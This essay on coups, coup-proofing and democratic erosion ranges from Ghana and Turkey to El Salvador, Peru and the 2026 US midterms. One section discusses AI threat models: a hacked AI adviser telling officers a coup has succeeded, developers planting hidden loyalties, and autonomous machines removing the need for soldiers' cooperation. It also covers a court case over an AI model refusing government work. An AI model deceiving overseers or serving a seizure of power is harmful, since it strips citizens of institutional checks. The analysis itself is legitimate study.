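Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation in which each person has reason to do what the others are doing. Both sides come from the same army and hope to run the country afterwards, so neither wants a civil war. Each officer tries to work out which side most of his colleagues will join, and joins it. Earlier writers often treated a coup instead as a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

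Singh closely studied seven coup attempts in Ghana and the failed 1991 Soviet coup. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had mattered little and that they had backed the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their men. In Moscow the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. But Yeltsin's camp convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters, as Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on parliament. Across the whole dataset, coups with higher-ranking leaders are more likely to succeed, because generals are better placed to shape what others expect.

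A small calculation shows why beliefs might matter so little. Suppose an officer gains 4 from being on the winning side and loses 10 from being on the losing side, and that defending the lawful government is worth an extra 2 to him either way. If p is his estimate of the plotters' chance of winning, he joins them when

14p − 10 > 6 − 14p

which means when p is above 16/28, or about 57%. An officer who cared nothing for the government would join at 50%, so his principles make a difference only when he thinks the contest is close. But if defending the government were worth 14 to him, he would not join at any estimate.

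Orbach mainly objects that some armies are full of officers of that last kind. When young officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, senior generals wavered until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. After that, nobody who thought the emperor divine could support the rebels. Singh could reply that every officer also learned from the order what all the others would do, so the case fits both explanations.

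The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is harder for Singh to explain. He advises plotters to seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won. The Turkish plotters did so, but Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh said on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters also have to shut down the stations they are not using. Orbach doubts that anyone can still do this in a modern country.

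Singh also gives civilians little weight, but his data start too late to include the Kapp Putsch, which suggests otherwise. In March 1920 troops hostile to the German republic occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Most army leaders refused to fire on them. But the trade unions called a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature. Kapp gave up after four days.

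### How rulers protect themselves from their own armies

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had stayed in power in a region where about half of 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980 had succeeded. All three gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of their own tribe or sect, built a second armed force beside the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They spent heavily on these measures.

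They also trained regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that this helps prevent coups because a skilled officer will plan to defeat the ruler's guard in case it fights, and will see that he needs many more units to do so. He then has to recruit more conspirators and send more messages, which makes the security agencies more likely to catch him.

A rival force can itself become a threat. Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, fell ill in 1983 and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades in Damascus, wanted to replace him. Hafez brought other special units into the capital, and the two sides faced each other for about a month in early 1984 before Rifaat gave way.

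Quinlivan chose his three rulers because they survived, so their cases cannot show how well coup-proofing works. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) compares failed and successful coups and finds that attempts are less likely to succeed where the ruler has forces that rival the regular army, mainly because some soldiers resist. But rulers with rival forces did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), a short account of her later book, De Bruin attributes the increase to resentment in the regular army and adds that rival forces make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. Her data cover 110 countries over fifty years.

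Other findings on coup-proofing are also mixed. Powell (2017) lists several studies in which it lowered the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that it helps rulers stay in office longer while the general risk of a coup remains high.

Coup-proofing also weakens an army against foreign enemies. In 1973 Syria gave its new tanks to units that it kept out of the opening attack on Israel. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Elected leaders accept this weakness too. Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister until 2014, divided and politicised his security forces, which then performed poorly against the Islamic State, but De Bruin considered his choice rational, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin publishes article on coup prevention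 in Iraq*.

All of this research is about armies that remove rulers, and De Bruin's book leaves out self-coups. To survive, a ruler needs the army only to stay in its barracks, but to close a parliament he needs people who will act. Quinlivan notes that security services, unlike the army, can bring down a regime just by failing to do their work.

### Venezuela after 2002 and Turkey's officer trials

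General Raúl Baduel, a paratroop commander, helped return Chávez to office two days after other officers removed him in April 2002. Chávez then pushed out officers he suspected, promoted loyal ones, and from 2005 built up a civilian militia that answered directly to him. Baduel became defence minister, but in 2007 he publicly opposed Chávez's plan to change the constitution. Police arrested him in 2009, and a court sentenced him to almost eight years in prison for corruption.

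Under Maduro, officers also ran ministries and much of the food supply, so they had a lot to lose if the government fell. Syria's rulers had done something similar with import licences. In April 2019, the opposition leader Juan Guaidó stood outside a Caracas air base with a small group of soldiers and called on the army to join him, but very few did. Loyalty could explain this, but so could Singh's theory, because a small group at one base did not look likely to win.

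In Turkey, prosecutors began accusing officers of plotting against Erdoğan's government in 2007. In the largest case, known as Sledgehammer, a court convicted more than 300 serving and retired officers in 2012, although some documents supposedly written in 2003 showed traces of software released later. A retrial ended in acquittals in 2015. By then the convictions had opened up many senior posts, and the government later accused many of the officers who filled them of joining the 2016 coup attempt. The purge was supposed to make a coup less likely, but it probably helped another group of plotters to rise.

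Police units fought the plotters that night, which fits De Bruin's finding about resistance. Afterwards the government moved the gendarmerie, a military police force, fully under the interior ministry and closed the military academies. *Keeping the Soldiers at Bay*, by Ülgül and Demir, compares Turkey before and after Erdoğan's party took office in 2002. It concludes that a country like Turkey will struggle to keep ambitious officers out of politics unless it uses several methods at once.

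Chávez and Erdoğan both made large changes to their armed forces soon after a failed coup, when their most determined opponents in the army had exposed themselves. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators split their forces without provoking retaliation, and starts from research that finds such timing essential. Both governments later acted against elected opponents mostly through courts and prosecutors, so coup-proofing probably mattered mainly because it removed the fear that officers would step in.

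### Soldiers who do not watch each other

Singh's theory helps explain what would change if machines replaced soldiers. A ruler who gives an unlawful order has to worry about what each officer expects the others to do, and coup-proofing is an expensive way to influence those expectations. The ruler would not have this worry with machines that obey one commander, because their obedience would not depend on what they expected others to do.

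Machines would also reduce the number of loyal people a ruler needs. Quinlivan calculated that the Alawites, the sect of Syria's ruling family and 12% of the population, could supply about 14 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants if every Alawite man between 20 and 39 served. Controlling a country in open conflict can take 20 per 1,000. If machines did a third of the work, the Alawites could in theory have supplied all the remaining personnel.

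For a leader to seize power with machines instead of soldiers, the machines would have to do a soldier's job without human help, and enough of them would have to be in service. Forethought points out that they need not replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. The chain of command would also have to end with one person, which Forethought thinks could happen almost by accident. In one of its scenarios, an army rushes robots into service during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

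In another scenario, which involves no robots, most officers come to rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the plotters could not silence rival channels, but officers who trusted one adviser might not check any others.

Loyal machines might not make a ruler safe. If creating a rival force provokes coups, announcing that machines will replace the regular army could provoke one too, while the officers still have their weapons. The ruler would also have to trust whoever builds and updates the machines, much as Asad had to trust his brother.

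Armed forces in late 2026 use AI mainly for staff work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the United States used Claude in the operation that captured Maduro, but human troops carried it out. Some drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator, but that is still far from being able to occupy a parliament, tell deputies from staff and hold the building for a week.

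Replacing military staff with AI could matter sooner than replacing soldiers, because a human planner or military lawyer who thinks an operation is unlawful can object before any troops move. According to Forethought, the military AI systems of 2025 only followed instructions and left their human operators to judge whether those instructions were legal.

### Rules for machines, and who could remove them

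The law-abiding AI that Forethought wants would also refuse to take part in coups. Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars developed a similar idea in 2025 under the name law-following AI. Like the officer in the earlier calculation who puts a value of 14 on defending the lawful government, such a system would give the same answer whatever it heard about who was winning. It faces other obstacles besides a packed court. Armies may not trust a machine to judge what is lawful in the middle of an operation, and a ruler could use AI to write a plausible legal justification.

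Some developers have published broader rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. It compares the model to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts before. Because the rule refers to legitimacy as well as law, it could still apply after a packed court had approved an order. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models and acknowledges that specialised ones may not fit it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out uses such as mass surveillance.

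Forethought also proposes splitting command, so that no one person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. The ruler would then face Singh's problem again, because he would have to convince each of a handful of people that the others had agreed. Buying military AI from several developers would reduce a different risk, that one company could leave hidden loyalties or the same flaw in every system.

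| Safeguard | What it protects against | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained to follow the law | Clearly unlawful orders | The developer, by retraining it, or a ruler whose judges decide what is lawful |
| Developers' rules on seizing power | Requests that are illegitimate even if a court approves them | The developer, or a government that buys from someone else |
| Split command | One person ordering a coup | Whoever can change the command rules, which may be the head of state |
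| Several suppliers | Hidden loyalties and shared flaws | The defence ministry |

A determined leader could remove most of these limits. Forethought still expects them to help, because many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. It also argues that some limits would be hard to remove, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

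In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation also barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the department. By 1 May the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

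Forethought was right that the government could not rewrite the terms, but it could replace and penalise the supplier. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations that penalised Anthropic, finding that it was retaliation for the company's public statements. Her order left the department free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

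An appeals court held that a supplier can count as a risk without meaning any harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. A government could use the same argument against a model trained to refuse unlawful orders, because such a model will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake.

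The government also has an argument that critics of concentrated power should take seriously, because an army whose software a private company can alter depends on people nobody elected. This is close to Forethought's own worry about hidden loyalties. The court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's research chief, argued on CNBC in November that weapons developers are part of the military's supply chain, so a supplier that forbids weapons development is a risk to it (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

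Seventeen former national security officials replied in a court filing that the department had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards. They warned that no company could promise safeguards if any limit the department disliked might lead to a designation, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. Discouraging companies from promising safeguards seems the more serious long-term effect, because other developers will have seen what happened to Anthropic because of its two exclusions.

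The dispute bears only indirectly on seizures of power, because the department asked for lawful uses and its request did not cover a coup. But that wording leaves the limits to whoever interprets the law, and during an operation that would usually be the department itself. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

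## How terms of office and election dates slow erosion, and whether AI can speed it

Many constitutions slow governments down by fixing the dates on which terms of office end, and obedient software in the army or the ministries would not bring forward the end of a judge's term. In a 1998 essay on time in democracy, Juan Linz defined democracy as government *pro tempore*. Voters hand over power for a fixed period and can take it back at the end, so the losers of an election know when they will get another chance. Schmitter and Santiso (1998), in *Three temporal dimensions to the consolidation of democracy*, add that the timing, order and rhythm of events can affect the outcome more than whether they happen at all.

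### Staggered terms and vacancies

Suppose a constitutional court has nine judges with nine-year terms, and one term ends each year. A new government that fills every vacancy has a majority after five years. If elections come every four years, it has to be re-elected first. If all nine terms ended on the same day, the government in office then could choose the whole court.

Unpredictable vacancies are a weaker protection than scheduled ones. Justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life, so vacancies depend on deaths and retirements. Donald Trump filled three seats in his first term and began his second in 2025 with six of the nine justices aligned with his party. A leader can therefore take office with a favorable court already in place because of appointments that he or his predecessors made years earlier.

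Fixed terms can also make leaders hurry. Linz thought that presidents who know their time is limited become impatient with opponents. In an interview with Gultasli, *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A ruler who expects to stay takes a little each year so that the country keeps prospering, while one who expects to leave soon takes as much as he can. Huq thinks Trump's second presidency has moved from the first pattern to the second. On this view, a term limit caps the damage a ruler can do but may encourage him to do it faster.

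### The arithmetic of work and waiting

The time a ruler needs to capture the main checks can be split into two parts:

total time = W/s + C

W is the work, such as drafting laws and screening candidates for loyalty, and s is the speed-up from AI. C is the time he spends waiting for fixed dates. The table uses made-up figures of three years of work and either one or five years of waiting.

| | Without AI | With AI that does the work ten times faster |
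|---|---|---|
| Five years of waiting | 3 + 5 = 8 years | 0.3 + 5 = 5.3 years |
| One year of waiting | 3 + 1 = 4 years | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 years |

AI alone saves the ruler 2.7 years, while a legal manoeuvre that cuts the waiting from five years to one saves four. Even infinitely fast software would leave him with the five years of waiting. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a task can save no more than the time that part takes. AI and the manoeuvre together save 6.7 years. AI is proportionally more useful when the wait is shorter, because it cuts the ruler's path by a third if he has to wait five years and by two thirds if he has to wait one.

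The formula probably overstates how much time AI saves, because it assumes that the work and the waiting happen one after the other. A government can draft laws while it waits for judges to retire. If it does all the work during the wait, the total is the longer of W/s and C. That is five years with or without AI, and AI would save time only if the waiting fell below three years. Some of the work is also bargaining with coalition partners, which AI may not speed up much. If bargaining takes one of the three years of work, the formula's total rises from 5.3 years to 6.2.

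The most important factor is whether the whole plan takes less time than the gap between elections. With national elections every four years, a plan that takes 5.3 years has to survive at least one, but a plan that takes 1.3 years may be finished before the next one.

### How rulers cut the waiting

| Manoeuvre | Example | Wait it shortened | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early election | Sri Lanka, 2024 | About nine months until parliament's term ended | The president's power to dissolve parliament |
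| Lower retirement age | Hungary, from 2012 | Up to eight years for each judge | A majority in parliament |
| Larger court | Venezuela, 2004 | Years until justices' terms ended | A majority in parliament |
| Emergency decrees | Turkey, 2016 | Hearings and parliamentary debate | A declared emergency |
| Redrawing districts early | United States, 2025–26 | Years until the next census | Control of state governments |

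Leaders can bring an election forward without eroding democracy. When Anura Kumara Dissanayake won Sri Lanka's presidency in September 2024, his party alliance held three of the 225 seats in parliament. He called an early parliamentary election, and the alliance won a supermajority. Nord and colleagues count Sri Lanka among the countries becoming more democratic, and list the abolition of its powerful executive presidency among the reforms under way in 2025.

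American states normally redraw their congressional districts once every ten years, after the census. Trump pressed Republican states, beginning with Texas, to do it earlier, and Democratic states responded by redrawing theirs. Huq also points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2026 that the president can dismiss almost any executive branch official. Congress had given members of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission long, staggered terms so that no president could replace them all at once. Presidents no longer have to wait for those terms to end.

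Most of these manoeuvres require the ruler to have already won a majority, so the election that gives him one may restrain him more than any other part of the calendar.

### El Salvador from 2021 to 2025

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019 without a majority in the legislature, and he still lacked one after sending soldiers into the chamber in February 2020. His party, Nuevas Ideas, had no seats until the election of 28 February 2021, when it won 56 of 84, exactly the two thirds needed to appoint or dismiss Supreme Court judges.

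El Salvador's constitution gives the fifteen Supreme Court judges nine-year terms and lets the legislature replace a third of them every three years. Four of the five judges in the constitutional chamber had begun their terms in late 2018. Ordinarily, Bukele would have had to wait until late 2027 for a majority there, and his party would have had to keep two thirds of the legislature's seats through two more elections.

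Instead, the new legislature dismissed all five by 64 votes on its first day, 1 May 2021. It also dismissed the attorney general. Bukele's supporters complained that the judges had blocked his pandemic measures. The constitution allows dismissal only for causes already set out in law, and the judges got no hearing. They declared their removal unconstitutional that evening, but police escorted their replacements into the court building. At the end of June the legislature chose five more Supreme Court judges. In two months it had picked ten of the court's fifteen judges, when the normal schedule allowed it to pick five in three years.

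In August the legislature passed a law retiring judges who were over 60 or had served for thirty years, about a third of the country's judges. On 3 September, just over six months after the election, the new constitutional chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid.

Bukele already had most of what he needed by March 2022, when gangs killed 87 people in three days and the legislature declared a state of emergency. The emergency led to mass arrests, and murders, which had been falling for years, became rare. In February 2024 he won about 85% of the vote, and his party won 54 of the 60 seats in a legislature it had made smaller.

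Bukele did wait for one fixed date, the change of legislature. To amend the constitution, one legislature had to approve a change and the next had to ratify it, so that voters could intervene in between. In April 2024, days before its term ended, the outgoing legislature approved a shortcut that would let a single legislature approve and ratify a change by a three-quarters vote. The new legislature ratified the shortcut in January 2025. On 31 July 2025 it used the shortcut to approve and ratify, by 57 votes to 3, amendments that abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term from five years to six, and brought the next presidential election forward from 2029 to 2027.

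The first day of the new legislature fits the definition of a decisive step well, since the constitutional chamber had been ruling against Bukele until then. Little erosion came before it, so the case supports the argument that terms and election dates slow rulers down better than the argument that slow erosion makes the last step easier. Bukele no longer had to wait for the judges' terms to end because one election gave his side enough votes to dismiss them. Staggered terms protect a court from a government with an ordinary majority, but they do little against one with that many votes. The case also gives little reason to think that drafting delays rulers, since the dismissals needed only a few pages of text and his deputies had two months between the election and their first session to prepare them.

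### The American score in 2025

The United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, although the country held no national election that year and no Supreme Court seat fell vacant. If terms of office and election dates slow erosion, it should have been slow in such a year. Nord and colleagues calculate that a fall of this size took over four years under Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten under both Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India.

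Trump could move this fast because most of the decline did not require him to replace anyone. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The Republican majority in Congress mostly stopped questioning and investigating the executive. Congress passed 49 laws that year, nearly all on minor subjects, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. When officials choose not to use a check they hold, the ruler does not have to wait for their terms to end, so C is close to zero.

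Nord and colleagues describe the electoral components as stable. But according to the V-Dem Institute, experts rate the conduct of elections only in years with a national election, so the 2025 figures for clean elections still describe 2024. The broader Electoral Democracy Index did fall, from 0.84 to 0.74, mainly because it includes freedom of expression. Putting the published figures into V-Dem's formula suggests that this fall and the weakening of checks and civil liberties each account for about half of the drop in the overall score.

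Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the report in a commentary printed with it. They object to its inflated language and its emphasis on population-weighted averages, and note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the index in 2025. But they do not dispute the American decline, which they call "the big story".

The comparison of speeds is easier to question. The same damage lowers the score more in a country that starts with a high one, and Turkey and Serbia started lower than the United States. Orbán rewrote Hungary's constitution, whereas much of what Trump did in 2025 rested on orders that a successor can withdraw. But the Supreme Court's decisions on dismissals and on presidential immunity from prosecution will outlast him unless the court reverses itself.

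### The midterms of November 2026

Voters got their first national chance to respond on 3 November 2026. Staggered terms slowed the opposition too, because only 35 of the 100 Senate seats were at stake (Outlook India, *US Midterm Election Results 2026*, 2026). Republicans held 53 seats, and the vice-president breaks ties, so Democrats needed to gain four. They gained at least seven and also won the House, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). From January they can block bills, reject appointees and investigate the administration, but they can't remove the president by themselves because that takes 67 Senate votes.

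In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026), the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky said that Trump's administration had tried to change the election by centralising voter lists, restricting postal voting and redrawing districts, but that "none of that worked". He credited lawyers and the courts, which often blocked the changes. Huq had pointed out earlier that states and localities run American elections, which makes a federal takeover very difficult. Faster drafting would not remove this obstacle either, because the president does not control the officials who would have to apply the new rules.

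Voting went fairly normally. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state, and NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) found no reports that they had interfered, although officials in New Mexico complained that some had questioned voters. Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which usually assesses US elections, did not observe this one because the government did not invite it, and its election office, ODIHR (2026), expressed regret. Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) found that 83% of voters thought officials had run the elections well nationally, including 63% of those who voted for Republican House candidates.

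Political scientists disagree about what the midterm result means. Frances Lee had predicted in September that the midterms would follow normal patterns. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), she says her optimism was too cautious, because the vote checked an unpopular president as usual and redistricting did not protect his party. Huq had expected the new map to be "largely immune to changes in popular preferences", and the election proved him wrong on that point. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026), McFaul thinks Trump's autocratic project is winding down. But he also quotes Levitsky and Lucan Way, who wrote in October that the country had crossed into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections are real but unfair. The midterm result is consistent with their claim, since rulers in such systems sometimes lose, as Orbán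 did.

A landslide is also weak evidence of what would have happened in a close election. The New Republic's *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn’t* (2026), an opinion article, estimates that Democrats, who won at least 257 of the 435 House seats, would have won 270 or 280 under fair maps. In a close year, losing twenty seats to the same distortion could have decided who controlled the House. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Langfitt that the result was so clear that it was hard to deny, and that voters had mostly rejected Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran.

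Still, the timing fits a wider pattern. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of episodes of democratic decline in the current wave have reversed, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. An early election may remove a leader before he has finished weakening the checks on his power, although leaders who survive one may simply have been stronger from the start. V-Dem's next score will describe conditions on 31 December 2026, so it will cover how the midterms were conducted but not what the new Congress does after it meets in January.

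### AI that drafts and cuts rules

Governments have begun to use AI for the kind of work that W represents. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary cost-cutting office, had built to find federal regulations to abolish. In its slides, DOGE proposed eliminating half of about 200,000 rules by January 2026. The housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, but employees told the newspaper that the tool had misread some of the law. By January, far fewer than half of the rules had been eliminated, and DOGE no longer existed as a separate office.

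After choosing which rules to cut, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal to repeal each one, let the public comment, answer the comments, and give reasons that will survive in court. Trump had tried to shorten this stage as well, with an April 2025 memorandum that told agencies to skip the comment period when they repealed rules they considered unlawful. This legal manoeuvre is meant to reduce C, but a judge may restore the rule.

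ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's AI model Gemini. Officials wanted a draft ready for White House review within thirty days, and the department's chief lawyer was content with rules that were good enough rather than perfect. Faster drafting may just move the delay to the courts if the drafts contain more mistakes.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet set up an office to help write and amend laws with AI, which the government expects to make lawmaking 70% faster. That could happen there because no opposition in parliament can hold up a bill. AI may therefore speed up lawmaking most in countries that already have few checks on the government.

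Opponents can use automated drafting to delay legislation. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president ruled out nearly all of them, so the tactic's success depends on who controls the chamber's rules.

None of these uses of AI shortened a judge's term or moved an election. A ruler who did not want to wait for terms to end or elections to come would still need a legislative majority like the one Bukele's party won in 2021.

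## Pressure on individual judges, legislators and officials

Bukele's party won exactly the two thirds of seats it needed. A ruler who falls just short of such a majority can try to get the missing votes from people already in office by paying them, frightening them or finding something to use against them.

Suppose a legislature has 120 seats and the government holds 79, one short of two thirds. To reach two thirds, it needs one of its 41 opponents to change sides. If each has a 5% chance of giving in, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If the government holds only 75 seats, it needs five of 45 opponents, and the chance that at least five give in is 7%.

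A government has fewer people to pressure in a court than in a legislature. Suppose each judge independently has a 5% chance of giving in. If the court rules five to four against the government, it needs to turn one of five judges and has a 23% chance of succeeding. If the majority is six to three, it needs two of six, and its chance falls to 3%. Adding one judge or a few legislators to the majority can therefore protect an institution better than making each member much braver. A government can also benefit from the removal of opposing votes, as when Venezuela's court suspended a few deputies.

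### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for Alberto Fujimori, who had closed Congress in 1992. Montesinos demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out how much he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

| Who took the money | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
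|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The figures for judges are the least certain. McMillan and Zoido had no amounts for 26 of the judges involved and assumed that the payments were monthly. A legislator's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. The judges' bribes were two or three times their salaries.

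Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos used money or favours to get twelve opposition members to join it, and paid five more to stay in their own parties as informants. He needed only 17 of the 69 opposition members. The party now had two votes to spare, so no defector could raise his price by threatening to go back. On the Supreme Court, Montesinos needed only three of the five judges.

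Earlier erosion probably kept the bribes paid to judges low. By 1997 Peru's government had moved 73% of the judiciary to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them, so a judge who refused a bribe from Montesinos risked losing her job as well as the money. However, no list of bribe prices from before 1992 is available for comparison.

### Why television cost most

Television owners were richer than judges, but many were deep in debt, which made them more willing to sell. McMillan and Zoido think bargaining power mattered more than the owners' finances. Montesinos needed only some of the corruptible judges and legislators, but he had to buy every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him.

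They also think more was at stake with television. Citizens, like Singh's officers, usually act only if they expect others to join them. A broadcast tells everyone about an abuse and lets everyone know that the others have heard. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and J is 1 if he controls the judges. They argue that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0

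so judges add to the value of captured media but are worth nothing without them. That last claim seems right for secret bribery, which exposure ruins. It fits openly packed courts less well, since Venezuela's justices were useful to the government even though everyone knew who had chosen them.

Using force hurt Montesinos more than offering bribes did. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million. After the channel reported in 1997 on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, and with it his right to own the channel. Protests followed in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the move.

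Montesinos never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played journalists a leaked tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and then the bribed channels did too, despite Montesinos's threats. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. According to McMillan and Zoido, about 1,600 people faced criminal charges.

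Montesinos kept the tapes because they could ruin anyone who turned on him, including the president. He also blackmailed people with films from hidden cameras in a brothel. The recordings helped keep his network loyal for years, but it collapsed within weeks after one of them became public.

### Spyware and hidden recorders

Intelligence services can now collect compromising material by hacking a target's phone. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can copy a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used it 33 times in 2019 to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages from his phone. Citizen Lab also found Pegasus on the phone of Ewa Wrzosek, a prosecutor who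 had clashed with the Law and Justice government.

In 2024 Poland's new prosecutor general reported that the security services had used Pegasus spyware on 578 people since 2017, many of whom may have been ordinary criminal suspects. In Spain, Citizen Lab identified more than sixty targets linked to the Catalan independence movement, including legislators. Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 people with a judge's approval.

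There is better evidence about older methods of pressuring judges. In Colombia the intelligence agency DAS, which answered to President Álvaro Uribe, spied on Supreme Court judges who were investigating legislators' links to paramilitary groups. An agent recruited court staff to hide a recorder in the room where the judges met. In 2015 the Supreme Court sentenced the agency's former director to 14 years in prison. The spying did not stop the investigations, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting Uribe seek a third term.

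### Threats against American judges

The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) gives the number of threats to federal judges that its investigators recorded. The federal fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Threats to judges | Different judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 |

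There are about 2,600 active federal judges, so roughly one in seven received a threat in 2025. The total peaked in 2023, and if the rate up to June continues, the total for 2026 will be about 490. But incidents that the Marshals classed as significant rose 57% in fiscal 2025, according to Inkstick's *What's Driving Rising Threats Against US Judges*. Threats may have become more serious without becoming much more common, or officials may have changed what they class as significant.

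Two studies published around the end of August 2026 describe threats against US judges. For one, New York University and Berkeley researchers interviewed 34 federal judges appointed by presidents of both parties, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (2026). For the other, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, interviewed 35. One judge had considered changing a ruling because of threats. Another, who heard an immigration case involving the Trump administration, received more than 700 threatening calls and built a safe room after someone leaked the floor plans of the house, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Studies reveal that US judge pondered changing ruling in response to threats*.

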